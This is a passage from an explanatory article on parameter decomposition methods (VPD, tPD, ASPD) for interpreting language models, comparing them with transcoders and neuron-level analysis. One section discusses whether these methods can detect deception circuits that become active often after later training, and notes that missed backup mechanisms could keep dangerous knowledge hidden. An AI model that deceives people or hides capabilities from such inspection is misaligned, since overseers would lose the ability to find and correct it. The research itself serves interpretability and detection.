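Bussmann also counted how many parts of a small decomposition had two or more close matches in a larger one, which would suggest that they had split. The share was 57% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But if VPD's parts often have no close match at all in another run, few of them could have two. That makes the low share weaker evidence against splitting than the flat count.

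Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the disagreement between runs matters. Networks may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case no method should be expected to settle on one. But that would make it harder to call any particular part *the* mechanism for something.

### Attention spread across heads

Attention layers have been difficult to analyse with dictionary methods. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, and each head separately computes how much information to take from each earlier position. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, although a single behaviour can involve several.

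VPD splits the query and key matrices into parts, and the attention score then splits into contributions from pairs of parts. For head *h*, a word at position *t* and an earlier word at position *s*, the score is:

$$Z^h_{t,s}=\sum_{c,c'}\big(x_t\cdot V_{Q,c}\big)\;\big(U^h_{Q,c}\big)^{\top}R_{t-s}\,U^h_{K,c'}\;\big(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_s\big)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the later word activates query part *c*, and the last measures how strongly the earlier word activates key part *c′*. The middle factor measures how well the two parts fit together in that head at the distance between the words, which *R* encodes.

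Sharkey used this to study how the model's second layer attends to the previous token. One head puts about 60% of its attention there, and others in the layer also attend to it, but less. A single pair of parts, one query and one key, appears to drive the behaviour in all of them. Both parts are important on more than 96% of tokens, and their fit is strongest at short distances. Deleting the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while deleting any other query part had no visible effect. This deletion result is the most convincing evidence. The parts also have weights in several heads, but that is weaker evidence because VPD allows every part to span all the heads from the start.

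The same query part also works with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, which is often further back. A more selective query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches key parts for "it" and "there". This part helps the model detect phrases like "there is", but it also links verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

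### How the model predicts "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find out how, Bushnaq kept the subcomponents fixed, learned new importance values for this one prediction, and made the remaining subcomponents the nodes of an attribution graph. Bushnaq did this once using the importance values directly as masks, which is the simpler test, and once with random and damaging masks.

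| Probability of "her" | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| Parts scaled by their importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Damaging masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret as two paths. One starts at "princess", passes through parts that respond to female names and other words about women, and uses attention in the last layer to carry the information to "lost". The other responds to "lost" as a verb and raises the probability of pronouns that might follow.

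Some of this also holds in the original model, where deleting the part at the end of the first path changes the top prediction to "his". The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". For "The prince lost", the simpler test again left six parts, but these were less specific to one gender. Running them on the princess sentence produced "his", which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

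But the six parts leave out some of the computation. They are enough to produce "her", but not to suppress other processes that would produce something else. Learning a graph with random masks didn't fix the problem, since the resulting 14-part graph also fell below 0.0005 under attack. Even the 150-part graph is incomplete, because its 0.443 is below the original 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it.

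Small graphs often predict the answer better than the original model does, which they treat as a further warning sign. This is weak evidence, because the 150-part graph also predicts the answer better than the original model. The procedure rewarded a high probability for "her", not a match with the original model's 0.586.

In a second example, the model assigned ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Deleting the relevant attention outputs in the second layer reduced this to 0.015, so the prediction depended on them. When the same outputs were deleted from the graph, the probability was about 1.000 under the simple masks and 0.021 under the damaging ones, so only the damaging masks reproduced the original model's dependence on those outputs.

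Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that much earlier work on finding circuits probably has the same flaw, because it didn't include a worst-case test. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and they didn't retest other people's circuits. But others had found similar problems. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and two failed. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori found that pruning can produce circuits that were not really present in the original model, even when they are easy to interpret.

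### Why the graph is not yet an algorithm

Even a complete attribution graph would not show how the parts combine, because each arrow describes one part's influence on another for a single prompt, not the rule that produces that influence. The arrow's value is the product of three numbers: how active the earlier part is, how important it is, and how much a small change in it would affect the later part.

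Suppose two parts, *a* and *b*, each have an activation and an importance of 1. A later part might compute *a* + *b*, or it might compute ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which for values of 0 and 1 is positive only when both are 1. Each arrow has a strength of 1 under either rule, so nobody could tell from the arrows which one the network uses. But if *a* is deleted, the first rule still gives 1 while the second gives 0.

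The arrows can also be too weak because they rely on gradients, which can be misleading here, as they were in APD. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say they have not yet explained the model's computation. Their early measurements suggest that most parts interact with few others inside the MLPs, but they call the measure crude.

### Editing the model

If the parts are real, changing one should have a predictable effect. Clive-Griffin and Bushnaq tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". They found six parts in the third layer that respond to the "eyes". They kept one part's reading direction and changed its writing direction to point at the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

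The edit worked without any training, but fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix, worked better when there was enough data. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 surrounding tokens on each side less than the edit did, but caused more disturbance across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

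The edit shows that the part's reading direction detects emoticons well, but it gives little evidence of what the part originally did, because it replaces the writing direction. Goodfire's summary therefore goes too far in presenting the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real mechanisms in the model. The experiment also counted success only at tokens where this part was important, so it didn't test whether the part detects all emoticons.

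Bushnaq's June 2026 follow-up, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, is better evidence because it only rescales parts the model already has. It tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Rescaling one part in the last attention layer did this with about four German tokens of training data, while LoRA needed 32. The best multiplier was negative, so it reversed the part instead of removing it.

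The training objective protected only English, but French and Spanish were also almost unaffected. LoRA often damaged them, even when confined to the same matrix. Both methods damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the part was not purely German, despite its automatically generated label. Bushnaq also calls the comparison "cheating" in a sense, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. When a reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, Bushnaq replied that it was unclear what the equivalent edit would be.

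## Can the method reach larger models, and how does it fit Goodfire's aims?

The forum post that announced VPD in May 2026 described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they call 67 million parameters small and expect larger models to expose problems they haven't foreseen. Goodfire also thinks the method will probably need further iteration.

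The careful version has proved more accurate. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a decomposition of a larger language model that covers the whole model and meets VPD's conditions. To reach larger models, researchers have either decomposed only the weights behind a chosen task or relaxed the conditions.

### The cost of a full decomposition

VPD's main run processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train its target model. But VPD needs far more computation per token, because it also has to train the importance network and run the model repeatedly with different masks. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) give rules for counting the operations in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Applying these rules to the published settings gives roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about four times as many as it took to train the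 model.

On this estimate, the importance network accounts for a little under half of the compute and the search for damaging masks for about 40%. If the ratio to training compute held at larger sizes, decomposing a frontier model would take several times as much compute as training it. Whether it would hold depends on how many tokens a larger decomposition needs, which nobody knows.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve the same two parts of the method. The importance network takes in 27,648 numbers at each position and makes 38,912 predictions, and both figures grow with the model. It is a plain transformer, and they suspect a more specialised design would predict better. They would also like it to predict how detailed a description must be before each part is worth including, so that one decomposition could give both short, rough accounts of a computation and long, accurate ones.

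The search for damaging masks keeps a separate setting for every subcomponent at every position in a batch, about 1.3 billion settings in total. Deeper models may need more search steps, and each step requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

Tuning is also an obstacle, because Bushnaq and colleagues usually have to readjust the importance penalty and two learning rates for each new model. If the penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly. If it is too low, too many parts stay active. Large language models have no known correct decomposition to check the settings against, and every failed attempt takes a full run.

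Broad training text, as well as size, may make a model harder to decompose. The team also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories, and found its parts and attribution graphs cleaner than those of the main model. The two-layer model was smaller, but its training text was also much narrower.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

Antoine Vigouroux, a researcher at MATS, and Sharkey avoid much of this computation with targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which looks only for the parts that the model uses on chosen inputs instead of decomposing the whole model.

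Running the ordinary method on those inputs doesn't work. Suppose the second input is the only one ever present in the toy network that squeezes five inputs through two dimensions. Four of the five entries in a part's reading direction are then always multiplied by zero, so training leaves them arbitrary. The part would reproduce the output correctly on the second input, but deleting the part could affect the other four inputs unpredictably.

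tPD therefore trains on the chosen inputs and on ordinary text side by side. It keeps the remainder Δ, but lets it hold everything that the chosen inputs don't use:

| | On the chosen inputs | On ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant subcomponents | Scaled down in the most damaging way | Scaled down at random |
| Remainder Δ | Scaled down in the most damaging way | Always at full strength |
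| Importance penalty | Applies to subcomponents only | Applies to subcomponents only |

The model has to work on the chosen inputs without Δ, so the subcomponents must contain everything needed for those inputs. Anything needed only for ordinary text can stay in Δ, where it incurs no importance penalty. The penalty also applies on ordinary text, which discourages subcomponents from being active there unnecessarily.

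Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the toy network's 100 functions and recovered exactly three parts on the input side. This took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500, and allowing five subcomponents per matrix was enough.

They then applied tPD to the 67-million-parameter model, choosing CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, as the target:

| | Full decomposition | CSS only |
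|---|---|---|
| Computation | 100% | About 7% |
| Subcomponents in use | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Subcomponents important at a typical position | 205 | 90 |

Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the CSS decomposition reconstructs the model's predictions at least as well as the full one. The comparison is uneven, since CSS is much narrower than the mixture of text and code that the full decomposition covers.

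A model built from the 1,638 parts alone diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly. So the parts capture something specific to CSS, but 0.6 is still a sizeable error, slightly larger than the divergence caused by changing a 50:50 prediction to 90:10.

Deleting all 1,638 parts would damage other abilities too, because the model uses many of them elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead picked parts that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such parts made the model worse at CSS but didn't change its performance on the other languages.

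Their largest model had 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters, three times as many as VPD had decomposed. They targeted only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". tPD found 248 subcomponents, and deleting the ones specific to either line removed that line's completion with almost no effect on other text.

They also tried to rewire the model by swapping the writing directions within two pairs of parts, each pair having one part for numpy and one for pandas. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other tokens barely changed. This is better evidence than the deletions, because training had rewarded parts for being removable but not for being interchangeable. They tried only these two swaps, and both worked.

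Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, however, that memorised completions are an easy case. They also warn that a model may have several mechanisms for the same task. If one is enough to reproduce the output, the importance penalty favours leaving the others in Δ, where nobody would see them. To look for such backups, they compared the effect of deleting a part from the full model with that of deleting it from the extracted parts alone. If the deletion matters only in the extracted parts, something else in the full model is probably compensating.

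In a toy network built to have backups, tPD missed many of them. The test also gave preliminary signs that tPD missed backups for CSS, though not for numpy and pandas. A missed backup could preserve dangerous knowledge that someone is trying to remove from a model.

The targeted parts are not simply a selection from the full decomposition, either, because parts that are always active together and in the same proportion on the chosen inputs can merge into one. In the 67-million-parameter model, the two import lines together used 77 targeted parts but activated 1,708 parts of the full decomposition. The choice of inputs therefore partly determines which mechanisms tPD appears to find.

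### Tying the parts to activations

In September 2026, Cao and two colleagues at the University of Florida, all independent of Goodfire, published Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). It reaches much larger models by changing what a good decomposition has to do. ASPD pairs each rank-one part of a matrix with one entry in a dictionary of activations, and the part is switched on exactly when its entry is active.

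For a matrix with input *x* and true output *y*, ASPD minimises two errors:

$$\Big\|\,y-\sum_{c:\,a_c>0}u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\Big\|^2+\big\|\,r-d(a)\,\big\|^2$$

Here *a<sub>c</sub>* is the activity of dictionary entry *c*, and *u<sub>c</sub>* and *v<sub>c</sub>* are the writing and reading directions of the matching part. The first term makes the active parts reproduce the matrix's output. The second makes the same dictionary reconstruct *r*, a set of nearby activations, through a decoder *d*, as a sparse autoencoder would. On average, 32 parts are active at a time.

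ASPD is easier to train than VPD in a deep model because its training signal for each matrix comes from that matrix's own output. VPD's signal comes from changes in the final prediction, so it has to travel back through every later layer to reach the matrix.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, using the odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 20%:

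| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder recast as parameter decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also deleted the parts that most affected a chosen feature and compared the result with deleting the same number of parts at random. On Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, while VPD's were no better than random.

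These results give reason to doubt that VPD will work unchanged on larger models, but they don't prove that it can't. Cao and colleagues used the same weight for VPD's importance penalty on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was one of the most sensitive settings. Adjusting the penalty automatically did not change the overall results. The editing test also favours ASPD, because it scores changes at the matrix's output, which ASPD trains on but VPD does not.

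More importantly, ASPD drops the two requirements that Sharkey's case for weights depends on. Its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the inactive ones don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and found mixed or harmful effects on the measures they used. But without these requirements, little prevents the feature splitting that led Sharkey to abandon activation dictionaries.

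Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, into 442,368 parts, a number they set in advance at 6,144 per matrix. They found parts of a well-known circuit that works out which of two names should complete a sentence, and deleting one query part and one key part largely suppressed the attention pattern involved. So ASPD can decompose a larger complete model than VPD has, and its parts can be useful, but they have a weaker guarantee of faithfulness.

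### Circuits that are active most of the time

Training with less compute would not resolve the forum reader's worry about deception circuits that are active on many tokens. The reader guessed that these circuits might be active on about one token in 10,000 during initial training, but far more often after later training if they were driving dangerous behaviour. The author who replied cited the two parts behind previous-token attention and said that separating frequent circuits should in theory lower the training loss.

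How much the loss falls when each circuit has its own part depends on how often the circuits are active. Suppose a matrix contains two circuits, each needed on a share *q* of tokens, independently of the other. If each circuit has its own part, an average of 2*q* parts are important per token. If both parts mix the two circuits, both are important whenever either circuit is needed, for an average of 2(2*q* − *q*²).

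| Share of tokens needing each circuit | Important parts per token, separated | Important parts per token, mixed | Saving from separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

The author was therefore right in theory. But the incentive almost disappears for circuits that are nearly always active, and imperfect training could easily miss it. tPD could make this worse. If someone targeted only text in which a model deceives people, the circuits involved might be active throughout that text and merge. Adding similar text without deception to the inputs might help separate them.

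### Designing networks deliberately

Goodfire's stated aim is to understand neural networks well enough "to be able to intentionally design them", with more of the properties people want and fewer of those they don't. Goodfire published a post by Thomas McGrath on this idea, *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*, in February 2026, before VPD's release. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such design requires understanding how parameters implement algorithms.

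The editing experiments serve this aim most directly. The numpy and pandas swap is the best example, because Vigouroux and Sharkey predicted a specific new behaviour and produced it by rearranging existing parts. In the German experiment, described in *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, results improved immediately when Bushnaq switched from adjusting several parts to adjusting only the one whose label mentioned German alone. The readable decomposition helped guide the training, even though the label later proved too narrow.

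These edits all change or remove something a small model had already learned. Designing a network would also require controlling what it learns in the first place. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update in terms of the model's existing parts, which might show what the model learns from that update. They also suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Both ideas are still proposals, but they would be valuable for catching unwanted behaviour early.

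### Are neurons already readable?

Some of Sharkey's colleagues think training a decomposition may be unnecessary. In its summary of VPD, Goodfire wrote that neurons and attention heads often lack a clean, interpretable role. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argued nearly the opposite in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, an image model that helped persuade researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata therefore argues that fixable design problems, rather than superposition, made the original model's later layers messy.

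Cammarata thinks many neurons that still look mixed have grown outwards from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function and another 7% or so had two related functions. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

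*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predictions of strong activations based on the descriptions also undid 73% of the repairable damage from deleting a neuron.

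| | Parameter decomposition | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main study | 67 million parameters | About 35 billion parameters |
| Units of analysis | Learned parts of weight matrices | Existing units in the MLPs |
| Covers attention | Yes | No |
| Training needed to find the units | About four times the original model's | None |

The neuron work was done at a much larger scale, but its ablation result comes from an easier test. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations together. VPD's developers had rejected this kind of test because parts whose effects cancel each other out can pass it. Searching for the most damaging subset of weak activations would show whether neurons withstand an attack better than VPD's parts do.

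The VPD experiments didn't settle the matter the other way either, since they compared VPD's parts with transcoders, not neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge research suggesting that neurons give a more economical description than people had thought. The two groups studied very different models, so neurons could be hard to interpret in the small one and much clearer in the large ones.

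Both groups say their approach studies a model on its own terms. Cammarata objects to having to train a second model before any research can begin, and gives sparse autoencoders as the example. The objection also applies to VPD, whose importance network is far larger than the model it explains. VPD's defenders can answer that its parts, unlike a dictionary's entries, are pieces of the original weights. The groups are also in contact. The VPD paper's acknowledgments include McGrath and Curt Tigges, who both later co-authored the neuron paper.

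Some support for studying neurons comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous commentator testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's neuron research but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

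The approaches could be complementary. VPD's clearest findings concern attention, which has no neurons of this kind. In the MLPs, VPD's parts act through neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues still need to explain how the parts interact there. That would be easier if the neurons were readable.

For now, the neuron work is attracting more outside interest. In *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, The Information reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and said Cammarata's research particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive.
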